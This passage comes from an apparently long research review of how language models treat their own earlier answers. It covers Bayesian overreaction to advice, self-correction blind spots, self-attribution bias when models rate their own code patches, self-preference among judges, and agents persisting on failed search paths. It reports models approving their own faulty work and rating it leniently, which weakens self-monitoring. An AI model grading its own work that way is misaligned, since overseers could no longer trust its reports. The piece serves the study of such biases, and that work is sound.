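Seeing its own answer made Gemma stubborn, yet opposing advice moved it much too far. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, shows by how much. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. If Gemma is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which has a 30% chance. If Gemma is wrong, the adviser is right, which has a 70% chance. Gemma's confidence should therefore fall to

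$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 63\%.$$

That is a drop of 17 points, so Gemma should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence drops averaged 2.58 times the correct size, enough to take it from 80% to about 37% and make it switch. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence changed by about 1.1 times the correct amount. Gemma 3 27B overreacted to opposing advice by a factor of 3.4 and GPT-4o by a factor of 2.44.

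Gemma's switching shows the same thing. With two options, Gemma should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than Gemma's confidence in its first answer. The table compares this threshold with the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time, again with its first answer hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched below |
| --- | --- | --- |
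| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the top row, Gemma usually gave up an answer it was 70% sure of, even though the adviser's 50% accuracy was no better than a coin toss.

The two biases can coexist because they shift confidence in opposite directions. After the experimenters allowed for the extra confidence Gemma gained from seeing its own answer, opposing advice still moved its confidence twice as far as it should have. In the example, Gemma's confidence would rise by about 21 points from seeing its answer and fall by about 34 from the advice, ending near 67%. That is close to the correct 63% only because the two errors largely cancel out.

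A similar pattern held across the experiment. Under opposing advice, Gemma's final confidence was on average 0.30 too low when its answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was shown. Removing only the choice-supportive bias would therefore have worsened Gemma's calibration when it received opposing advice. GPT-4o's confidence was 0.31 too low with its answer hidden and 0.25 too low with it shown, so in that model the effect of advice nearly always outweighed the choice-supportive bias.

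It's less clear why opposing advice has so much influence. Sycophancy, a habit of deferring that models may have learned from training on human preferences, doesn't seem to explain it alone, because a merely deferential model should also overreact to agreement, and Gemma barely did. Gemma also wasn't responding to criticism, at least when its answer was hidden. In that case it was told only that another model had answered "a", so it could recognise a disagreement only by comparing that answer with its own current leaning.

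The advice also arrived in the user's turn, which may have given it extra weight. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, built conversations in which the user and the model assign conflicting values or colours to the same items, then tested whose version the model later follows. Most chat-trained models favoured the user's. In the 2026 version of the paper, training on human preferences strengthened this tendency and training on reasoning weakened it. A model may therefore appear more willing to abandon its answer in a study that puts the rival information in the user's turn than in one that puts it elsewhere.

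In debates between models, labeling an answer as a model's own can make the model less likely to keep it. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had five copies of a model answer a question, then showed each copy its own answer and one peer's before it answered again. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, when the two answers differed, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model adopted its peer's answer more often than it kept its own, by 61 percentage points. Without the labels, the gap fell to 2 points. The debaters were copies of the same model, so neither answer deserved more trust and the gap should be close to zero.

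Most of the debating models deferred to their peers, although Mistral 7B preferred its own answers on school mathematics. These results don't fit easily with those from Gemma, which held on to its own answer and ignored one credited to another model. One difference is that the debaters had to choose between two labelled answers, whereas Gemma's test changed the label on a single answer and kept the adviser the same. A model could well give its own earlier answer more weight than an earlier answer from another source, and give a new challenge more weight than either.

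### Missing an error in one's own turn

An agent often works without an adviser and has to notice its own mistakes. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested this by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's own turn starts with the answer 3. Llama corrected the error in the user's message, but when the error was in its own turn, it stopped writing without correcting it.

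Tsui defines the "blind spot" as the share of a model's ability to correct errors that disappears when the error is in its own turn:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's turn}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, answered very easy questions correctly 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when it was in Claude's own turn, a blind spot of 57%. Its blind spot on school mathematics was 33%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%.

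The models were clearly able to correct many of these errors, but leaving them uncorrected doesn't mean the models were defending them. When the error is in the user's message, a model starts a new turn and has something to reply to, whereas when the error is in its own turn, it is partway through an answer and hasn't been asked to check anything. The design can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of ownership, so Tsui limits the claim to a text's role in the conversation and leaves authorship aside.

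Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Such a large effect fits better with a habit of carrying on than with a stake in being right. Tsui traces the habit to training data. In five common sets of ordinary training examples, the typical example has no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections of reasoning examples, the typical example has 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Models trained to reason had small blind spots, and some were slightly better at correcting errors in their own turn than elsewhere. Since the leading models now reason before they answer, 64.5% is probably far too high an estimate of their blind spot.

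However, the role of the text does seem to matter inside the model. Tsui measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between an error in its own turn and the same error in the user's, then subtracted that difference while the model processed an error in its own turn. This raised the share of school mathematics errors that Llama 3.1 8B corrected from 1.9% to 25.8%. Subtracting a random pattern of the same size left the rate at 1.9%. "Wait" hardly changed this part of the model's activity, so it must work some other way.

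All of these errors were planted. Tsui also collected mistakes that small Llama and Qwen models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Moving a real mistake out of the model's turn usually didn't help, perhaps because the model didn't know the right answer. Some of the successes may also have been luck, since each model was getting a second attempt. If the payroll agent's diagnosis is wrong because the agent misunderstands the tax code, it won't matter much whether the prompt attributes the diagnosis to the agent or to someone else.

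### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have repeated the Gemma experiment exactly on 2026 models, but two studies from June 2026 come close. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed an answer in either the model's turn or the user's and measured the model's confidence that it was correct. They did this with all four options of each MMLU question, so wrong answers as well as right ones were presented as the model's own. Because the experimenters supplied the answers, the selection problem from the human studies doesn't arise.

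Confidence was higher on each of three measures when the answer was in the model's own turn. The table shows the difference in percentage points. The six open models are from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

| Measure of confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of replying that the answer is true | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
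| Choice of words, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the open models' totals were 135% to 243% when the answers were in the user's turn and 198% to 315% when they were in the model's own turn. Much of the extra confidence therefore went to wrong answers.

Some extra confidence would make sense in ordinary use, where a model's turns usually contain answers it chose, but here the experimenters planted wrong answers three times out of four. The prompt in the percentage version also asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, so stated ownership changed along with the answer's position. Gemma's results suggest that the word "your" could account for a good part of the effect.

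GPT-5.2's gap was nearly three times as large when it described its confidence in words as when the experimenters read it from a probability. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that a model's answer probabilities follow the evidence, while its stated confidence follows how ready it is to commit to an answer. If so, experiments that ask a model how sure it is may find a larger ownership effect than those that read its answer probabilities.

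The other June study, *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), found that models were more likely to abandon a correct answer when told that they had written the opposing argument. Each of seven models first wrote an argument for a wrong option. In a new conversation, the model answered the question and, if it was right, was then shown the argument. In half of the cases, the prompt included a note that the argument "was produced by you in a separate earlier session". On average, models gave up their correct answer 48.7% of the time without this note and 55.7% with it.

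The note, which truthfully told the model that it had written the argument, increased switching in every model, by 18.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, 7.0 for GPT-5.1 and 0.9 for Gemma 4. Without the note, authorship made little difference on average. Models switched 50.2% of the time when the argument was their own and 48.6% when an argument of the same length came from another model. The note therefore mattered more than actual authorship. However, the study did not test a note crediting the argument to another named model, so some of the increase may come from naming any author.

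In this experiment, both the answer and the argument against it belonged to the model, and the model gave the argument more weight when it was labeled as its own. A tendency to defend past decisions would have favored the answer it had just given. So a line in the payroll agent's notes such as "you concluded yesterday that the tax table is at fault" could lead the agent to abandon the fix it is working on, even if the fix is correct.

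## Self-rating experiments: does a model judge its own work more kindly?

Operators often ask an agent to check its own work before they use the result. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), ten models converted old code into a modern form and then checked their own conversions. In 262 cases the new code behaved differently from the old, and the models approved 31.7% of these faulty conversions. Five models approved almost none of their own errors, while one approved all of its own.

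A model may approve its own faulty code because it favors its own work or because it repeats an earlier mistake. If it misread the old code while converting it, it will probably misread it again while checking, and it might have approved the same conversion from anyone. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter has to show the model the same code twice, once as its own work and once as work of unknown origin.

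### One patch, rated in different places

Khullar and colleagues ran this comparison in March 2026 on ten models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They used SWE-bench, a set of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch works. To get plenty of wrong patches, they picked issues that an older Llama model had failed to solve. Each model read an issue and the relevant files, wrote a patch, and rated how correct the patch was. The rating request came in one of three forms:

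- Afresh: in a new conversation, the user shows the model "a proposed code patch" and asks for a rating.
- In an earlier turn: the patch is in the model's own previous turn, and the user asks for a rating of "the above patch".
- In the same reply: the user asks the model to write a patch and then rate "your patch".

Khullar and colleagues call it self-attribution bias when a model rates work more favourably because the work appears as its own.

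To measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones, they used AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{working}} > r_{\text{failing}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{working}} = r_{\text{failing}})$$

Suppose the payroll agent has written four patches. When it sees them afresh, it rates the two working ones 9 and 7 and the two failing ones 5 and 3. In all four pairings of a working patch with a failing one, the working patch is rated higher, so AUROC is 1. When the agent rates the patches in its own turn, it gives the working ones the same ratings but the failing ones 8 and 4. The working patch rated 7 is now below the failing patch rated 8, so AUROC drops to 0.75. If the agent had added one point to all four ratings, their order wouldn't have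 changed and AUROC would have stayed at 1, so AUROC doesn't detect leniency that applies equally to all patches.

In the experiment, AUROC was 0.99 when models saw their patches afresh, 0.92 when the patches were in an earlier turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated a patch in the same reply. That means models rated a failing patch above a working one in about 1, 8 and 11 of every 100 pairs, respectively. AUROC fell mainly because models gave failing patches higher ratings, while their ratings of working patches changed less. Khullar and colleagues found similar leniency when models judged how risky their own actions were.

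Self-justification theory predicts extra leniency towards one's own failures, but this experiment only weakly supports it. A working patch already rated 9 can rise by only one point, so the limit of the scale could explain some of the difference. More importantly, the rating prompts didn't include the test results, so the models had no bad news to explain away, unlike Staw's students or the payroll agent with its two failing tests. Showing the model the failed tests before asking for a rating would test the theory better.

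The AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high, since reviewing patches is usually harder than that suggests. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches for the web framework Django, including wrong ones that looked plausible, and wrongly accepted far more patches than they wrongly rejected. The failing patches in the SWE-bench experiment were presumably easier to spot. A reader commenting on Khullar and colleagues' LessWrong post, *self attribution bias when ai monitors go easy on themselves*, also noted that nearly every rater seemed to score GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, which is odd if the ratings track correctness so well. The direction of the change is therefore more likely to hold on other code than its size.

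### Telling a model that it wrote the patch

Khullar and colleagues found that telling models a patch's author typically moved their average ratings by no more than half a point out of ten. Ratings moved far more when a model's own patch appeared in one of its own turns in the conversation.

This comparison used ratings of security risk for insecure patches, so we can only assume that the same holds for ratings of correctness. The patches with a named author were also always in the user's turn, so even when the prompt said "you wrote this", the layout suggested that the model hadn't. In the Gemma experiment, where the answer seems to have stayed in the model's own turn, crediting it to another model removed the ownership effect. Nobody seems to have tried this with a patch.

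Placing a patch in the rater's own turn doesn't seem to be enough to raise its rating either. Khullar and colleagues had models rate the correctness of their own and each other's patches, with each patch presented both afresh and in the rater's own turn. Ratings in the rater's own turn were higher mainly when the rater had really written the patch. For most other pairs of models, the increase was small or absent. AUROC stayed at 0.99 for another model's patches, even when they appeared as the rater's own.

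Two details in the paper make this result less certain. The text describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater for all the AUROC figures, but according to a figure caption, GPT-5 wrote the patches and rated them as its own, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as another model's. If the caption is right, the rater changed along with the authorship. According to an appendix, the rater in the cross-model tests was also told that a different model had written the work. If so, the stated ownership changed too. If the same model rated the same patches each time, neither problem affects the drop from 0.99 to 0.92 and 0.89.

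When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues planted quiz answers in a model's own turn, the model's confidence did rise, possibly because the answers were so short. A one-letter answer looks the same whoever wrote it, but a long code patch contains many small choices of naming and layout, and a model may react differently if it would have made different ones.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that telling models whose work they were rating clearly affected the ratings. They had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200. The models then rated these selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. The wording of every element was fixed, so no model could recognise its own selection by its writing style. In the prompt, the researchers labelled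 each selection either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and each label was true half the time.

Selections labelled as the model's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, and who had actually made them had no detectable effect. The effect of the label is fairly close in size to the one Khullar and colleagues found, despite the apparent contradiction. It is 7% of the range on a 1-to-7 scale, while their half point is 5% of the range on a 0-to-10 scale. They call the effect of stated ownership weak because they compare it with the much larger shifts they found in the model's own turn. In a follow-up on research proposals, Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect of about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The label raised ratings of novelty but lowered ratings of feasibility.

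Roughly two thirds of the gap in the story task came from models marking down work labelled as another model's, rather than from kindness to their own. Chae and colleagues had also collected ratings without any label. Compared with those, the "own" label raised scores by an average of about 0.15 points, and the "another language model" label lowered them by about 0.28. GPT-5.5 only marked others down, while Claude Opus 4.7 only marked itself up. Separating these two effects requires an unlabelled condition.

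Naming a model family is a weaker hint than "your own", and its effect is less consistent. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to rate the writing in four documents, changing only the filename. When the filename attributed a document to the model's own family rather than a rival, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated it slightly lower on average (by 0.10 points out of ten), as did GPT-6.1 Sol (by 0.04), while Gemini 4 Argon rated it slightly higher (by 0.05). But Sonnet's difference varied widely between documents, from 0.56 points lower to 0.75 points higher, so a test with a single document could easily have found a strong bias in either direction.

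### What a fixed patch rules out

Self-rating has the same selection problem as Staw's experiment, because a model that writes a patch presumably finds that kind of patch sensible. Khullar and colleagues avoid it by having the same model rate the same patch both times. Suppose a patch deserves a rating of $q$, the model overrates it by $s$ because it shares the misunderstanding that produced it, and seeing the patch as its own adds $b$. Then

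$$r_{\text{own}} - r_{\text{fresh}} = (q + s + b) - (q + s) = b.$$

If the payroll agent's patch deserves a 3, and the agent rates it 6 when seeing it afresh and 8 when it appears in the agent's own turn, the second rating is 5 points too high. Self-attribution bias accounts for only 2 of those points, and the other 3 would remain however the patch was presented.

The subtraction works only if the fresh presentation hides who wrote the patch. If a model recognised its own style there, it might be lenient in both conditions, and the difference would understate the bias. This probably matters little, because Khullar and colleagues reported in the LessWrong discussion that models shown patches afresh were hardly more lenient towards their own than towards other models'.

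Models' recognition of their own text could also explain why authorship adds to the effect of position, but models are poor at identifying their own work in this setting. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) placed a single text in a model's own turn and asked whether the model had written it. They estimate that accuracy was within five percentage points of chance for all twelve models analyzed when the alternative texts came from equally capable models. Models did better when they compared two texts in a user's message. They also tended to claim authorship of whichever text they judged better, so such a claim may only reflect approval of the text.

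A model may react to its own text even if it can't identify the text as its own. G. and Lindsey found that models are more certain about the next word when reading their own answers, and that this reaction relies on a different internal mechanism from the one models use when asked whether a turn is theirs. They followed the reaction through the training of OLMo-3, an open model with published versions from each stage. After the first stage of chat training, the model was more certain about its own text than about other models' text only when the text was in its own turn. After later stages, this was also true of text elsewhere. That fits the patch ratings, where authorship and position had their largest effect together, but it's only a possible explanation, because being certain about the next word isn't the same as thinking a patch is correct.

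Some models track which turn a message appears in, regardless of who wrote it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same messages in the model's turn, the user's turn and the system message. In 13 of 25 open models, the internal activity for the model's own turn clearly differed from that for the other two. Altering this part of the activity changed how models played a guessing game in which the right move depended on who had written an earlier message. The game never asked who that was, so position can affect a model's behaviour even when authorship isn't mentioned. The other 12 models lacked this signal, so results from one model may not carry over to another.

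The conversation itself may also affect the rating. A user who asks for a rating without complaining might seem to have accepted the patch, which would make a high rating more natural. But that should also raise the ratings of planted patches, and those mostly didn't rise. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether the bias came from the steps that led up to the patch. An experimenter could test this by pasting the whole conversation, including those steps, into a user's message as someone else's work. If the model were just as lenient, the bias would come from the steps rather than from ownership.

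### Choosing between its own answer and others

Many studies of how models judge their own work measure self-preference, a tendency to favour one's own text over other texts. This differs from self-attribution bias because a model can show self-preference without knowing or being told which text is its own.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked the same answer. All eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, favored their own answers. Revealing which model wrote each answer weakened this preference by about a tenth of a place.

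Every judge here ranks the same answer, but the judges differ, so the selection problem returns. Suppose a model believes that drug A is the best treatment. It will recommend drug A in its own answer and give a high rank to any answer that recommends drug A, even one written by another model. The 1.22 places combine this agreement with any real favouritism.

Questions with known answers help, but only partly, to show whether a model's preference for its own work is justified. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used them to separate justified self-preference from the harmful kind, where a model prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one. When only one of two answers to a maths problem was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still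 preferred its own in 86% of cases.

Even the 86% needn't be favouritism, because a model also judges badly on problems it gets wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In a reading test, Llama 4 Scout had a 35.3% probability of choosing its own wrong answer over a correct one, only 6.5 percentage points higher than for another model's wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B was 7.6 points *less* likely to choose its own. After this correction, about half of the earlier findings the researchers re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

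*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports the largest effect on code. Twelve models judged whether programs would pass specific tests. Pombal and colleagues calculated how often each judge wrongly marked failed tests as passed. They then divided the judge's rate for its own programs by its rate for programs from unrelated models. The ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

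GPT-5's ratio overstates how much it favors its own work. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code in the study, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the errors left in its own programs are likely to be ones it has trouble seeing. Other models' programs contain errors that GPT-5 would have caught while writing. The ratio therefore includes cases where GPT-5 misunderstands a problem in the same way when writing and when judging, an effect that Khullar and colleagues remove by keeping the patch fixed.

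Self-preference may also come from familiarity. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly, and suggested that the models might prefer it because it was theirs. Later work found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model usually finds its own text very predictable, so it would rate that text highly even without recognising it. Preference could also lead to apparent recognition, since St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to claim text they like.

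Models may also prefer AI-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by a person and by a model. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time. Beyond this general preference, they favoured their own text by only about 2 percentage points, which could have been chance, but the experiment was too small to reliably detect a preference of less than about 3 or 4 points.

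Familiarity can't explain self-attribution bias nearly as well, because the patch is equally familiar wherever it appears. It could matter indirectly if a model attends more to familiar text in its own turn. That would be consistent with G. and Lindsey's results.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 did before rating its own work, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce self-attribution bias. This test covered only that model and used ratings of how harmful code was. Results on self-preference are mixed. Chen and colleagues found that models preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before judging. But Pombal and colleagues found no reduction from more reasoning on an instruction-following test, and Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of a reduction.

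More reasoning can make a judge more accurate without reducing its bias toward its own work. Suppose the payroll agent rates a failing patch 6 when it sees the patch in a fresh context and 8 when the patch appears in its own previous turn. With more reasoning, the agent finds another bug and lowers the ratings to 4 and 6. Both ratings are now more accurate, and the agent will less often prefer its own bad patches to good ones, but the self-attribution bias is still 2 points.

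Finding a bug doesn't always lower the rating, either. In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, the Claude 5.5 models accepted fewer wrong patches when they put in more effort, but in many of the reviews where they accepted one, they had described the defect.

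## Agents continuing a failed line of work

An agent's rating of its own work isn't enough to predict whether it will continue that work. To test whether ownership affects what an agent does next, an experimenter has to start the agent on a failing line of work and see whether it changes course. Xiao and Yu did this in November 2026 with ten models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba.

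### The Norwick Trials

Each agent answered questions by searching a small collection of 19 to 29 documents, most of them a sentence or two long. A program had invented all the people and organisations in them, so no model could answer from memory. One tool searched the collection and returned up to three titles with snippets, and another opened a document. The agent could make 12 calls before it had to answer.

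One question was "Which organization was founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials?" Four documents together give the answer. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation, which Dagny Hollman headed. Hollman later left to start Cobalt Laboratories in Harrowgate. A second trail leads from the Trials' organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to Meridian Analytics, but it never connects to the curator.

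Xiao and Yu started some agents on the second trail. They planted up to ten searches in the agent's own turns, beginning with the organising committee and Kalvane's biography, and followed each with the results the search tool would actually have returned. The user then told the agent to continue where it had left off. The planted searches didn't count towards the 12 calls, so these agents had as many chances to find the answer as agents that started afresh.

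An agent made a "strategy switch" if at least one of its later searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail (at least two of the three on a full page). This definition is generous, since an agent could pursue Kalvane for ten more calls and still count as having switched on the eleventh. But it ignores which documents the agent opens. In the Norwick example, the first page of planted results already lists the document about the Halcyon delegation, so an agent could begin to turn back by opening it, without searching at all. Such an agent would probably search for Hollman soon afterwards, but a few may have returned to the productive trail without being counted.

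### How much the dead end adds

Ten planted searches also make the context longer, which might affect an agent wherever they lead. Xiao and Yu therefore wrote a neutral history with the same format and nearly the same length, made of searches for unrelated documents. If $p_0$, $p_N$ and $p_D$ are the switch rates with no history, a neutral history and a dead-end history, then

$$p_0 - p_D = (p_0 - p_N) + (p_N - p_D).$$

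Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of cases with no history, 87% after a neutral history, and 23.5% after a history of the same length that followed a failed path. Of the total drop of 76.5 points, 13 came from having a history of that length and 63.5 from the failed path.

With no history, every model switched every time. The table shows what happened after ten planted searches.

| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead end | Effect of the failed path (points) |
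| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

Eight of the nine models tested switched less often after the dead end. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, couldn't be tested this way because its safety layer blocked the fabricated tool calls. More capable models weren't reliably better at abandoning the failed work, since the effect on Opus 5 was about twice that on Haiku 4.5.

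Xiao and Yu present this as a test of sunk cost, but other causes could also explain the result. The answer to the question is an organisation, and the dead-end history includes one, Meridian Analytics, while the neutral history contains no candidate answers. Some agents may therefore have stopped because they thought they had finished. The instruction to continue from where they had left off could also matter, because an agent that obeyed it after searching for Kalvane would look further into Kalvane, while an agent with a neutral history would have no earlier lead to pursue. Much of the drop in Qwen's switch rate also appeared after only two planted searches, which would be surprising if wasted effort were the cause.

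### The same notes, credited to someone else

To test the effect of ownership, Xiao and Yu rewrote the dead-end steps as a list of notes, one line per search, and put the list in the user's message. They introduced the notes as either the agent's own work so far or a previous assistant's. In both versions, the notes were in the user's message and no model had done the work, so only the stated ownership differed.

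If staying on the failed trail counts as defending it, the ownership effect is the rate at which agents switch trails when given a previous assistant's notes, minus the rate when given their own. Xiao and Yu detected no effect in any of the ten models, and for eight of them they could rule out an effect larger than 5 points in either direction. The largest estimate was Qwen's, at −8.0 points (95% confidence interval −15.6 to −0.3). Qwen switched away from the other assistant's trail less often than from its own, the opposite of what self-justification predicts. This difference was not significant on an exact test ($p = .056$), even before correcting for testing ten models.

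This looks like good evidence against an ownership effect, but the test may have been too easy to show one. The paper gives the difference between the two switch rates but not the rates themselves. Its confidence intervals strongly suggest that most models switched nearly every time. For Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval is 1.9 points either side of zero, the same as elsewhere in the paper when agents switched every time in both conditions. The intervals for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna fit rates of roughly 97% or more. If nearly every agent switches regardless of who did the earlier work, the test can reveal little about ownership. Only Qwen's interval clearly suggests that many of its agents stayed on the trail.

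Opus 5 switched 85% of the time when the dead end was in its own turns as tool calls, but apparently about 100% of the time when the same steps were notes in the user's message, even when the notes were described as its own. This could be because the model treats steps as its own work when they appear in its own turns, which would fit with the patch ratings by Khullar and colleagues. But the notes are also shorter, with one document per search instead of up to three, and they come without the instruction to continue from where the agent had left off. Pasting the full record of tool calls into the user's message, as a transcript of someone else's session, would give a fairer comparison.

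### Dead ends of the agents' own making

In an exploratory version, Xiao and Yu let the agents start from scratch but rigged the first five searches to favour documents from the dead end. The agents wrote these searches themselves, so they had actual authorship as well as ownership by position.

Most agents that went on to a sixth search soon found the productive trail, but many never got that far. Only 25 of Qwen's 200 runs reached an unrigged search, and 24 of those 25 switched. This 96% switch rate can't be compared with the 23.5% after a planted dead end, because the agents that kept searching may have been those least satisfied with what they had found. Across all 200 runs, Qwen's switch rate is 12%, but that counts agents that answered early as if they had refused to change course.

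Opus 5 mostly avoids this problem, since 199 of its 200 runs reached an unrigged search. It switched in 85.4% of those runs, almost exactly its rate after the planted dead end. This suggests that having really done the failed work made no difference to Opus 5, but the two tests aren't well matched. The self-made dead end was half as long and used up five of the agent's 12 calls, leaving fewer to recover with. Neither test included a version in which the agent inherited the dead end from someone else.

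### Staying with a chosen goal

A search agent that follows Kalvane for too long might not realise that the lead is useless. In the fishing-net game from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, a March 2026 comparison of people and models, players could see each option's value on every turn.

Players filled a net with one animal, either crabs, octopuses or fish, and on each turn the game offered different numbers of each. Players could switch to another animal at any time, but doing so emptied the net. Suppose a net holds 30 animals and already contains 18 crabs. If each turn now offers two crabs or ten octopuses, filling the net with crabs takes six more turns, while starting again with octopuses takes three, so the player should switch.

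The researchers estimated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. They call this the indifference point. It is 0 for an ideal player, positive for a player who stays too long and negative for a player who gives up too soon. Each model played 40 games.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
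| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't in the table because it kept its first animal throughout 30 of its 40 games and switched only once in each of the others. Centaur, a model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, was at the other extreme and switched too readily. Gemini came closest to people overall, but the human data were public, so it may have been trained on them.

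Sonnet 4.5's behaviour is a very clear case of persistence. It could still have nothing to do with ownership, since every player chose their own animal and nobody took over a half-filled net, which leaves no comparison. A simple test would be to have the game pick the first animal for half of the players.

### Lessons from an earlier run

Agents often rely on notes from earlier sessions. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested in October how such notes affect the next decision. Each of 256 invented tasks had two tools and a log showing which was more reliable. For example, one tool had worked in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145. Nakayashiki scripted an earlier run in which an agent used either the better or the worse tool, and the run ended in either a success or a random failure. A model read the record of that run and wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model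 then saw the log, the result of the earlier run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

The table shows how often 11 models, on average, chose the worse tool. For comparison, some sessions received an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

| Earlier run | With the model's own lesson | With an irrelevant note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better tool, succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool, failed | 11.6% | 0.4% |
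| Worse tool, succeeded | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Escalation of commitment would appear in the bottom row, where the earlier agent made a poor choice that failed. No model in that row stuck with the worse tool after reading its own lesson. The log made the right answer easy, so a weak tendency to defend the earlier choice might not have shown up.

The lessons caused the opposite problem, leading models to drop a good choice after bad luck. Qwen 3.8 Max did this 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Part of the cause was probably that, when writing lessons after a failure, models were asked to think about why the run had failed. Using the same instruction after success and failure, and letting the model write that nothing needed to change, cut the average rate from 11.6% to 3.1%. Most of the effect came from tasks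 where the log didn't show that failures were independent, so a cautious agent might also have taken a failure as a sign that the tool had broken.

The models had written these lessons themselves, but the prompt said only that the lessons came from earlier runs of the task. Nakayashiki did not give any model a lesson written by a different model, so the experiment can't show whether models trusted the lessons more because they were their own. The result does fit with what Nikeghbal and colleagues found when they told models that the models themselves had written an argument against their current answer. A model's earlier words can lead it away from a good decision as well as towards a bad one.

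### Taking over another model's run

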